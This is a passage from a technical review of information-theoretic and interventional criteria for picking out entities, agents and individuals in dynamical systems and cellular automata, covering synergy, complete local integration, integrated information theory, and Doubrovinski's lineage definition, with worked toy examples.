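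$$\text{Syn} = EI(S,E \to S') - EI(S \to S') - EI(E \to S')$$

In the parity system, this gives 1 bit of synergy, regardless of how often people normally press the button. In the copy system, setting the lamp determines its next state and setting the pilot light has no effect, so the method attributes the whole bit to the lamp. The method also distinguishes lamps that swap states from lamps that keep their own, because it calculates each lamp's influence on each next state separately.

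Yang and colleagues argue that redundancy disappears because the sources are independent. This greatly reduces the number of quantities to calculate, but whether independent sources can have redundancy is disputed. For S' = S AND E, their method agrees with the Hi-Fi measure but not with BROJA or MMI, which find redundancy even between independent inputs.

An ordinary mechanism can produce synergy under intervention. If an experimenter sets the weather and the heating independently, each with a standard normal distribution, their effects on the room's temperature simply add. This is the same sum of independent normal variables as before, so the formula gives 0.208 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas likewise caution that joint information in a system's behaviour does not prove that its parts combine in a complicated way.

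The method can also split the synergy acting on one part of a system. Suppose a lamp loses its state if the power fails, and pressing its button then reverses whatever state remains. If the lamp's state, the power and the button are all set at random, the synergy acting on the lamp's next state is 0.811 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits is synergy between the lamp and its surroundings, which Yang and colleagues call *flexibility*, and the other 0.311 bits is synergy between the power and the button. The term "flexibility" overstates what is measured here, which is only that the lamp's response depends on its present state.

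The amount of synergy depends on the choice of parts. Yang and colleagues construct a network of six binary units in three pairs. Each unit's next state depends jointly on both of the other pairs, so synergy appears to bind the units together. But if we record only, for each pair, whether at least one unit is on, the network becomes a ring in which each pair copies one other pair, and the synergy disappears. An investigator who merged units wherever they had synergy would miss this simpler description.

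When the true dynamics are unknown, Yang and colleagues fit a model to the data and intervene on the model. This works only if the model makes correct predictions for combinations that may be missing from the data. A model fitted to the copy system could learn either that the lamp's next state follows the lamp or that it follows the pilot light, since both rules fit every row of the data. The simulated experiment would then confirm whichever rule the model had learned.

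Real experiments would settle that question, but researchers could still disagree about how much synergy they had found. Jansma (2025) also argues, in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, that a causal decomposition cannot come from passive data alone. Jansma measures how far an experimenter can shift the average outcome by setting some of the sources while the others vary as usual. If people press the lamp's button one time in a hundred, setting the lamp's present state changes the probability that it will be lit next by 0.98. Setting only the button does not change this probability if the lamp is lit half the time, and setting both changes it by 1.

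By Jansma's measure, 98 per cent of the influence belongs to the lamp alone and 2 per cent is synergy. The method of Yang and colleagues attributes all of it to synergy, because it involves pressing the button half the time. Their figure describes the wiring, while Jansma's describes how much control each part gives in ordinary use. An investigator has to choose which of the two matters when deciding whether the lamp and its button form one system.

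## Wholes that cannot be divided without losing information

Twenty unrelated lamps score higher than one lamp on Krakauer and colleagues' autonomy measures, because those measures don't check whether a group can be split into independent parts. Other measures consider every way of dividing a candidate group and score it by the division that breaks the weakest ties. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with a system of four elements that form two separate couples. A cut through both couples breaks strong ties and makes the four look like a single unit, but a cut between the couples breaks no ties, so the system is two units.

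### Parts that make each other more probable

In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) apply this test to patterns of values, such as "the lamp is lit now and lit a minute later". A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts only an instant, so seeing one half makes the other half very likely, but barely changes the chance of finding a rock nearby.

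To score a pattern x, one divides it into parts x₁ to x_k and compares its probability with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. The lowest result over all divisions is the *complete local integration*:

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\text{divisions}} \left[\log_2 p(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 p(x_i)\right]$$

The pattern is an entity if this number is above zero. In the parity system, the row S = 0, E = 1, S' = 1 has a probability of 1/4. Splitting off any one value gives parts with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, whose product is 1/8, so the score is log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 1 bit. Splitting the row into three single values also gives 1 bit, so the row is an entity.

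| Pattern | Probability | Score of the weakest division (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity system, all three values | 1/4 | 1 |
| Parity system, any two values | 1/4 | 0 |
| Copy system, all three values | 1/2 | 1 |
| Copy system, any two values | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any pattern that always occurs | 1 | 0 |

In the parity system, the measure identifies the whole but none of its parts. *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts* (2013) compares four other measures of what a whole adds to its parts, and all four give the full bit for a three-input parity rule.

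The copy system has four overlapping entities: the triple and each of the three pairs. The lamp and its pilot light merge into one entity, although only one of them affects the lamp's future.

The score also depends heavily on how often a pattern occurs. Suppose two lamps on one switch are lit in one row out of 1,000. The lit pattern scores 9.97 bits, and the dark pattern scores 0.0014 bits. If nobody ever turns the lamps on, the dark pattern scores zero, and the lamps are no longer an entity even though their wiring hasn't changed.

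### Dependent parts that do not form an entity

Two things can depend on each other and still fail the test. Suppose a hospital has two generators that are never both off. They run together half the time, and each runs alone a quarter of the time. Each generator is on three-quarters of the time, so if they were independent, both would be on with probability 9/16. The actual probability is lower, at 1/2, so the pattern "both running" scores −0.17 bits. "First running, second off" scores 0.42 bits. By this definition, the generators form an entity only while one of them is off.

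Biehl, Ikegami and Polani prove that negative scores can arise in this way for patterns of any probability below 1. They do so by constructing a pattern that occurs either complete or with exactly one part missing. Such scores are awkward for a theory of living things because organisms often have parts that can substitute for each other.

In the regulator system, the result can change from row to row. With probability densities in place of probabilities and a gain of 1, a row in which the weather, the heating and the room are all at their averages scores 0.5 bits. If the weather is average, the heating errs by −2 and something else warms the room by 2, the room is again on target, but dividing it from the other two variables gives −2.4 bits, so this row contains no three-part entity. Over all rows, that division averages 0.5 bits.

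### Entities that last and move

A pattern can include values from different times, so the same test determines what belongs together in space and what counts as the same thing later. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani tried this on a system equivalent to two unconnected lamps that each keep their state, observed at three moments. The six values can be divided in 203 ways, including leaving them whole. Each possible history contained eight entities with 1 bit each, and none included values from both lamps. Each lamp had four entities: its full history and every pair of its moments, including the first and last without the middle one.

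They then added noise, so that at each step the joint state of the lamps stayed the same with probability 0.97 and changed to each of the three others with probability 0.01. The original eight entities were still by far the strongest in the histories where nothing changed, but weak entities now extended across both lamps, because the noise sometimes flips both lamps together. If one lamp keeps its state, the other is therefore slightly more likely to keep its state too. The pattern in which both lamps keep their state for one step scores 0.014 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for one lamp keeping its state.

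Some entities in the noisy system moved from one lamp's column to the other's. A grasshopper is a clearer example of an entity that moves. Suppose it starts on a random patch in a ring of eight and hops to one of the two neighbouring patches every minute. "On patch 3 now, on patch 4 next" has a probability of 1/16, but each of its two parts has a probability of 1/8, so it scores 2 bits. The hop is part of the entity, and nobody has to choose in advance a set of patches that will contain the grasshopper.

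However, after adding "and patch 1 is empty next", the score is still 0.19 bits. A grasshopper on patch 4 can't be on patch 1, so its presence makes patch 1 more likely to be empty, and the grasshopper plus a distant empty patch counts as another entity under the definition.

A theorem in the same paper gives some help in choosing among overlapping entities. Every way of dividing the system's whole history gets a score, and the theorem concerns the divisions that cannot be refined without raising that score. Their blocks are always entities or single values, and every entity is a block in at least one of them. For the two unconnected lamps, the finest division with the lowest score separates one lamp's history from the other's, as it should. In the copy system, the undivided whole has the lowest score. At the next level, three divisions tie, each splitting off a different column.

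Biehl, Ikegami and Polani write that they know of no formal problem to which these entities are the solution, and that without one the entities might be artefacts of a badly conceived approach. Their examples are also too small to show that the measure works on anything lifelike.

### Integrated information as a border rule

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness, but it contains a rule for drawing borders that we can assess separately. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from a network of units whose next states depend on their present ones. The rule has five steps:

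1. Choose a candidate group of units and treat everything outside it as background.
2. Set the group to each of its possible states equally often, and record what follows.
3. Find the next state that the group's present state most strongly favours, and the previous state that best accounts for the present one.
4. Cut connections within the group by replacing the signals they carry with random noise. Score each cut by how much it weakens the link to the next state or to the previous state, whichever loss is smaller.
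5. Find the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. The group's integrated information, φ, is the total loss from that cut.

For effects, with s the present state, s' the favoured next state and p_cut the probability after the cut, the loss is

$$p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p_{\text{cut}}(s' \mid s)}$$

The search gives a border to the group with the highest φ, excludes every group that overlaps it, and continues among the remaining units. A cut can remove one part's influence on another while leaving the reverse influence intact, so a group's φ is zero unless every part can influence every other part, directly or through other members.

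The even perturbation in step 2 is deliberate. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a system's existence should not depend on an observer's record of which states it usually occupies. This makes a large difference in a deterministic system. Take two lamps, A and B, that update every minute:

$$A' = A \ \text{XOR}\ B, \qquad B' = A$$

If both lamps are dark, they stay dark. Any record of them contains only constants, so every mutual information is zero, and so is the complete local integration. But if an experimenter starts the lamps in each of their four states, no two lead to the same next state. Without the connection from B to A, the dark state would follow itself with probability 1/2 instead of 1, a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the connection from A to B also loses 1 bit, and cutting both loses 2. The loss per connection is the same for all three cuts. In a tie, the theory uses the cut with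 the largest total loss, so φ is 2 bits. Lamp A alone scores 1 bit and lamp B alone scores zero, so the border goes around the pair. If each lamp makes an error one time in ten, the pair's φ falls to 1.37 bits.

This seems right for a dormant system, whose mechanism is still there when nothing is happening. But the calculation requires knowing how the system would respond to states it may never enter, and a table of observations doesn't contain that information.

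### Borders found in larger networks

In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to eight noisy units. Strong connections linked five of them, A to E, in a ring. F mainly influenced itself, and G and H mainly influenced each other. The rule placed borders around F (φ = 0.49), A to E (φ = 0.12), and G and H (φ = 0.06).

Marshall and colleagues also built up the ring one unit at a time. The score stayed low for A, AB, ABC and ABCD, because each of these sets could be cut without breaking a strong connection. It rose substantially only when E closed the ring. A search that stopped when adding a unit no longer raised the score could therefore miss the ring, just as it can miss a parity group.

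Duplication lowers φ, unlike complete local integration. In a system of four deterministic units, giving one unit the same rule as another cut the information about the system's cause from 4 to 1.5 bits, because two earlier states could then have led to the present one. The φ-based rule also places the pilot light, which influences nothing, outside the lamp's border.

The lamp's score depends on the version of the theory. Nothing influences the button, so the button and the pair both score zero, and the lamp is the only remaining candidate. In the 2022 version, the button is a background unit fixed in its present state, so the lamp's past determines its present, its present determines its future, and it scores 1 bit. In the version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* published in 2023, one has to infer the button's earlier state from the present. That state cannot be determined from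 the present, so a lit lamp is equally likely to have been lit or dark a minute ago. The lamp scores zero because it has no link to its past.

Because the perturbation is even, this result does not depend on how people use the button. If they press it only one minute in a hundred, the lamp still scores zero in the published version, but the pattern "lit now and lit a minute later" has a complete local integration of 0.985 bits.

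### Different variables and tied candidates

Even after we fix the distribution, we still have to choose which variables to perturb. Suppose a dial has four settings and only one turns a heater on. The heater is on a quarter of the time if we choose the dial's setting uniformly at random, but half the time if we choose the heater's state that way.

Redescribing a system can also move its borders. Suppose two lamps, A and B, swap states every minute, so A' = B and B' = A. The pair has a φ of 2 bits and each lamp alone has a φ of zero, so the rule gives one border. We can replace B with M, which is 1 if the lamps differ and 0 if they match. Then M' = M and A' = A XOR M. A and M together contain the same information as A and B, but A does not influence M, so the pair's φ is zero. A and M each have a φ of 1 bit, so the rule now gives two borders instead of one.

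Albantakis and colleagues would reply that the analysis should begin with the smallest physical units one can observe and manipulate, then compare coarser descriptions and keep the one with the highest φ. That favours the lamps over M if we already know which columns are lamps. In an unlabelled table we don't, and experimenters can set M independently of A as easily as they can set B.

Ties cause another problem. Suppose lamp B is connected to lamps A and C, with A' = B, C' = B and B' = A XOR C. With the background fixed in its present state, the pairs {A, B} and {B, C} each score 2 bits, and no other group scores as much. Marshall and colleagues say that tied groups with a member in common exclude each other, because neither is definite. In the published version of the theory, the next-best unique group replaces them, but that version treats the background differently, so both pairs score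 zero anyway. A tie-breaking rule makes the procedure return a single answer, but it doesn't show that this answer is more correct than the rejected candidates.

### The number of divisions

The Bell number Bₙ is the number of ways to divide n things into groups, including leaving them all in one group. Someone searching for entities also has to divide every smaller group of columns.

| Columns | Ways to divide the full set | Ways to divide all groups |
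|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 51 |
| 6 | 203 | 876 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 678,569 |
| 20 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |

At a million divisions per second, a single row of twenty columns would take 15 years. Storing the probabilities can be even harder. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani estimate that the full distribution for three steps of a seven-by-seven grid in the Game of Life would take up about 10³⁰ petabytes. They suspect that mathematical proofs will be more useful than computation for studying their measure.

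For a particular pattern, testing only two-part divisions can miss a division with a negative score. Suppose each of three lamps is lit half the time, any two are lit together 24 per cent of the time, and all three are lit 12.2 per cent of the time. When all three are lit, every division into two parts has a positive score. The division into three scores −0.035 bits, because independent lamps would all be lit slightly more often, 12.5 per cent of the time.

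This problem disappears if we average over all the values of the variables, because dividing a part further can never lower the average score. We then need to search only the two-part divisions, and twenty columns have 524,287 of them. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2018) uses Queyranne's algorithm to search these divisions without trying them all. The number of calculations grows as the cube of the number of columns, but the algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum only if the measure is submodular, which means it has a form of diminishing returns.

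Integrated information theory uses directed cuts, which outnumber undirected ones. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) counts 150 directed cuts for four units and 1,061 for five. Each candidate also needs its own set of cuts, and a network of n binary units has 2ⁿ states to perturb.

### Integrated wholes that are not agents

In the thesis that introduced the wider theory, Biehl describes agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. A soap bubble passes the test for an entity, so an agent must meet further conditions. Biehl and Polani do not define goals, but they define perception by comparing entities that share a past and have different possible futures. An entity perceives the difference between two environments if they give those futures different probabilities. A grasshopper that hops towards warm grass perceives warmth by this definition, while one that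 hops at random does not.

Integrated information theory sets no such conditions. The two dark lamps keep their 2 bits indefinitely without taking in anything from their surroundings or acting on them. Biehl also notes that earlier versions of the theory were designed for neural networks, which are inside agents, not for finding agents in a wider world.

A system can also regulate without being integrated. In the regulator system, influence runs only one way, from the weather to the heating and from both to the room, so no group of these variables can have a φ above zero. This holds whatever the gain, even if we replace the continuous values with a finite set of levels. A thermostat has a feedback loop, from its sensor to the heater, through the room's temperature and back to the sensor. The sensor and heater alone have a φ of zero because the heater affects the sensor only through the room.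 Any border drawn using φ that contains them both must therefore also contain the room's temperature, which the thermostat controls.

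## Identical copies in deterministic worlds

Two copies of a program that run on identical machines with identical inputs have the same content at every moment, so a measure calculated from content alone can't show whether they are two things or one thing recorded twice. In the copy system, a rare recording error could make the lamp and its pilot light differ. But a deterministic world has no noise, so exact copies in identical surroundings stay identical.

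*Individuality from information and intervention* tells copies apart by changing one of them and checking what else changes. Konstantin Doubrovinski directed the work, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. The paper studies worlds that are cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, where each cell in a grid has one of a few states and updates by a fixed rule that depends on nearby cells.

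### Information in a single object

Since a deterministic world has only one history, Doubrovinski measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because very few such records have a much shorter program.

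K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) had already used this kind of complexity in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* to infer causes from single objects. For example, if two long texts share an unusual passage, those two texts are enough to infer that one probably copies the other or that they have a common source. But if x is an exact copy of y, K(x|y) and K(y|x) are both only a few bits, wherever the copies came from, so this measure doesn't separate copies either.

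### Following an object through time

In Doubrovinski's framework, a region is any finite set of cells at one moment. A *step* links a region to another one moment later if every new cell depends on an old cell and every old cell influences a new one. Given the rule and the times, the cost of a step is

$$\max\{K(\text{new} \mid \text{old}),\ K(\text{old} \mid \text{new})\}$$

where "old" and "new" are the contents of the two regions, including their positions. A *chain* of steps costs as much as its most expensive step. The content of a cheap chain can therefore change completely, as long as it changes by only a few bits at a time.

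Chains in which a short program computes each step from the last aren't enough to identify an object. If a world starts from a simple pattern, a short program can compute the content of any region, so these chains extend everywhere, even through empty space. If the pattern is random, a chain can lose its information only slowly. For example, if the pattern holds a million bits and the program for each step is at most 1,000 bits long, a chain needs about 1,000 steps to reach empty space.

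The other requirement involves interventions. An experimenter replaces the content of a region, leaves the rest of the world as it was, and lets the world run on. For a chosen threshold of k bits:

- A region *transmits* to a later region if, for at least three-quarters of all possible replacements, one can work out the replacement from the later content with at most k extra bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region from the rule, the times and the original surroundings.
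- A region is *separated* from a later region if, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the later content carries at most k bits about the replacement.

A *lineage* is a chain of cost at most k in which every region transmits to every later one. At each moment, two lineages belong to the same individual if one transmits to the other, directly or through other lineages. An individual has divided if its lineages later fall into two groups.

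Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus. Workers replace a ship's planks one at a time, store the old planks and later build a second ship from them. At first, changes to the ship affect both later ships. Once the old planks are in storage, changes to them affect only the rebuilt ship, and changes to the repaired hull affect only the repaired ship. The original ship has divided into two individuals, and the definition does not determine which is the original.

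### Two worlds with the same history

Proposition 4 of the same paper proves that neither information about what happens nor a list of which interventions matter is enough on its own. Each of its two parts uses a pair of worlds with the same history.

The first part uses a row of cells that each hold two bits, a and b. We compare a rule that changes nothing with a rule that keeps every a in place and moves every b one cell to the right at each step. In both worlds, we write the same pattern of q bits into the a bits of two windows, A and B, with B starting L cells to the right of A, and set all other bits to zero. Since every b is zero, moving them changes nothing, so neither world ever changes and each contains two exact copies of the pattern.

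Now an experimenter overwrites both kinds of bit in window A at random. Under the first rule, B never changes, so the copies are causally separate. Under the second, they are not, because the new b bits reach B after L steps. B then carries about q bits of information about the change to A.

Every criterion that depends only on the run therefore fails, whatever information measure it uses. Krakauer and colleagues' measures, for example, would give both runs the same scores. Comparing many runs with different starting patterns might still work, because an observer would see the b bits move in runs where some of them were 1.

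For the second part, each cell holds m bits, where m is at least 2. One rule moves the content of every cell one cell to the right. The other does the same but also reduces the content to its parity, so the first bit becomes 1 if an odd number of the m bits were 1 and 0 otherwise, and all the other bits become 0. The starting pattern is q cells long, and each of its cells contains either all zeros or a 1 followed by zeros. Taking the parity leaves such cells unchanged, so the pattern moves in the same way in both worlds.

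The two worlds also match in which later regions an intervention on a given region can alter, but they carry different amounts of information forward. If m is 8 and the pattern is 100 cells long, a replacement contains 800 bits. The first rule carries all 800 forward, while the second carries only 100, because 2⁷⁰⁰ different replacements lead to the same later content. The moving pattern is therefore a lineage in the first world at any threshold above a small constant, but not in the second at thresholds below about 700 bits.

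No criterion that uses only the run and the list of which interventions affect which regions can therefore tell the two worlds apart. Leave-one-out experiments would give the same graph for both worlds if each cell were treated as one variable, but different graphs if each bit were a separate variable. Under the parity rule, changing a cell's second bit alters the first bit of the next cell, which never happens under the other rule. The result thus depends on treating each group of m bits as one cell.

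### Ay and Polani's information flow

The tests for transmission and separation build on an earlier measure. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare it to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. Their *information flow* from A to B, with other variables S held at set values, is

$$\sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} p(a \mid do(s)) \sum_{b} p(b \mid do(a,s)) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\, p(b \mid do(a',s))}$$

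The fraction compares the distribution of B after setting A to one value with its average over the values that A would naturally take.

Ay and Polani also gave an early example of two systems with the same history. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are always in opposite states and both change every minute. Each lamp copies the other's last state in one design and reverses its own last state in the other. We can't tell the designs apart by observation alone, but if we hold A's present state fixed, the flow from B to A's next state is 1 bit in the first design and zero in the second.

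In another of their examples, two influences cancel. X and Y both copy a fair coin W, and Z = X XOR Y, so Z is always 0. The flow from W to Z is zero if nothing is held fixed, but 1 bit if an experimenter holds Y fixed, because Z then depends on W. Holding other variables fixed can therefore reveal a flow as well as block one. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that we can't expect information flow to obey a chain rule, and that it is unclear how well a measure based on disturbing a system describes the undisturbed system.

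Doubrovinski proves that, apart from locating the later region, transmission and separation are versions of Ay and Polani's measure for one particular history, with all replacements equally likely and the surroundings kept as they actually were. We can then count how many replacements lead to each later content instead of calculating Kolmogorov complexities. If 2⁷⁰⁰ replacements lead to the same content, identifying the right one usually takes about 700 more bits. Ay and Polani's measure has no counterpart to the requirements that content changes gradually and that a short program can locate the later region.

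### One square becomes four

The main theorem concerns a square grid of two-valued cells. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a parity rule, so the law is fully synergistic. Interventions still reveal the influences, because changing one cell while leaving the others alone always changes the next states of its four neighbours.

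Suppose the grid is empty except for a parent pattern in a square of side q. The simplest parent is a single lit cell. After one step there are four lit cells, one on each side of the original position. After two steps there are again four, each two cells from the original position, because the other contributions cancel in pairs. For larger patterns, the grid contains four exact copies of the parent whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q.

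At other times the grid can look scrambled, but four squares of side q, moving outwards by one cell per step, always contain all the information in the parent. The outermost column of the right-hand square is an exact copy of the parent's right-hand column, because only a straight path can reach it in time. The next column combines the parent's next column with the column we already know, so we can recover the whole parent one column at a time.

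Under the same speed limit, no influence travels faster than one cell per step. The four squares are already moving apart at that speed, so from time q onwards a change to one can never reach another. Doubrovinski proves that, for any parent, these lineages form one individual at time 0 and four by time q at the latest. This holds for all thresholds between a constant and about q² bits, or close to 10,000 bits for a square of side 100.

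That theorem starts with the four moving squares already chosen. To find descendants without choosing them first, Doubrovinski looks for regions that meet four conditions:

1. A short program can locate the region.
2. Its content determines what change somebody made to the parent.
3. Its cells are connected by direct influence.
4. It is close to the smallest size that meets the other conditions.

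The first condition prevents one from collecting informative cells one by one from all over the grid, and the last excludes huge regions containing several copies. Connectedness rules out "chimeras", such as half of the left-hand square joined with the opposite half of the right-hand one. A chimera is the same size as the parent and determines it exactly, but its halves are in separate individuals.

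At sufficiently large powers of two, every region that meets the four conditions overlaps exactly one of the moving squares and shares nearly q² cells with it, provided the thresholds are small compared with q². The behaviour between those times is still only partly understood. For a parent of side 4, Doubrovinski counted the square windows of the same size that determined the parent at each of twelve times. He found four windows at ten of those times, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20. Doubrovinski conjectures that searching over all descendant lineages would also give four individuals from time q onwards.

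Requiring connectedness may exclude other kinds of copying pattern. Hintze and Bohm (2025), in *Rethinking Self-Replication*, traced ancestry in a cellular automaton called Outlier to find clusters of live cells that produced at least two exact copies, with neither copy descended from the other. One cluster appeared 2,439 times in the first 10,000 steps and reproduced for 15 generations. Between one copy and the next, the pattern often consisted of several separate clusters that later merged. A connected region containing all of them would have to include the empty cells in between, which conflicts with the requirement that the region be small.

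Hintze and Bohm's method is computable, and it traced nearly 32 million appearances of clusters. But it records only whether one cluster contributed to another, not how much information it passed on. If we extended the method to cells with more than two states, it would produce the same ancestry graph for both worlds in the second part of Proposition 4.

### Obstacles to using the definition

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, although a short program that outputs a string proves that the string's complexity is low. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss using computable measures instead. Counting replacements avoids the problem for part of the definition, but a region of 100 two-valued cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible replacements, too many to check one by one. The parity rule is unusually convenient because linear algebra can count them without listing them.

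Doubrovinski's theorems contain unspecified constants, which depend on the programming language used to define complexity. If these constants add up to more than 100 bits, the theorem about four individuals does not apply at any threshold for a square of side 10.

In the first part of Proposition 4, the two copies count as two individuals under the rule that changes nothing and as one under the moving rule. This result requires a threshold k roughly between q and 2q and an observation long enough for the b bits to travel from A to B. If k is clearly below q, the fixed windows stop being lineages under the moving rule, because the b half of any change soon leaves them.

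An experimenter must also be able to overwrite any region and rerun the same world with everything else unchanged. This is easy in a simulation but usually impossible elsewhere. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) points out that one can sometimes calculate the effects of interventions from observations instead. But if the experimenter doesn't know the rule, every relevant combination of values has to occur in the data, and in a deterministic world many never do.

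Their test shows that measuring influence doesn't necessarily locate objects. They used a one-dimensional automaton, rule 54, in which gliders travel across a repeating background. Ay and Polani's information flow was about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because the same rule operates in both. Transfer entropy, which measures how much a neighbour's state improves a prediction based on a cell's own past, did pick out the gliders. But it uses only observations, so it can't distinguish worlds with the same history.

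Finally, someone has to choose what counts as a cell. Renaming cells or their states changes Doubrovinski's thresholds by at most a constant, but merging several cells into one can change the result. If any recoding of the whole grid were allowed, a single run would have no definite parts, and nobody could tell two copies from one.

### Copying without agency

Under the parity rule, random specks divide the same way as an intricate pattern. Doubrovinski also defines *autonomy*, which requires that changes inside a region carry over to its descendant and that changes just outside it do not. But under this rule, how well a region meets this requirement depends only on its shape and the time elapsed, not on its content, so a square around a carefully designed pattern is no more autonomous than an empty square of the same size.

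*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) adds a test for whether an object takes part in its own copying. To pass, the object must consist of a description and a machine, and the description must stop multiplying if an experimenter removes the machine. No pattern passes under the parity rule, because the rule copies whatever remains after the removal.

We can't tell from observation alone how such a machine reproduces either. Suppose an object has two offspring identical to itself. In one world, the offspring's machines are built from the description, while in another they are copied from the parent's machine. The family trees are identical until somebody damages the parent's machine, after which offspring inherit the damage only in the second world.

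Doubrovinski says an object has "agency" if it passes the test of removing the machine, but an object can pass without perceiving anything or having goals. Kenton and colleagues also require that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and the test doesn't check this.
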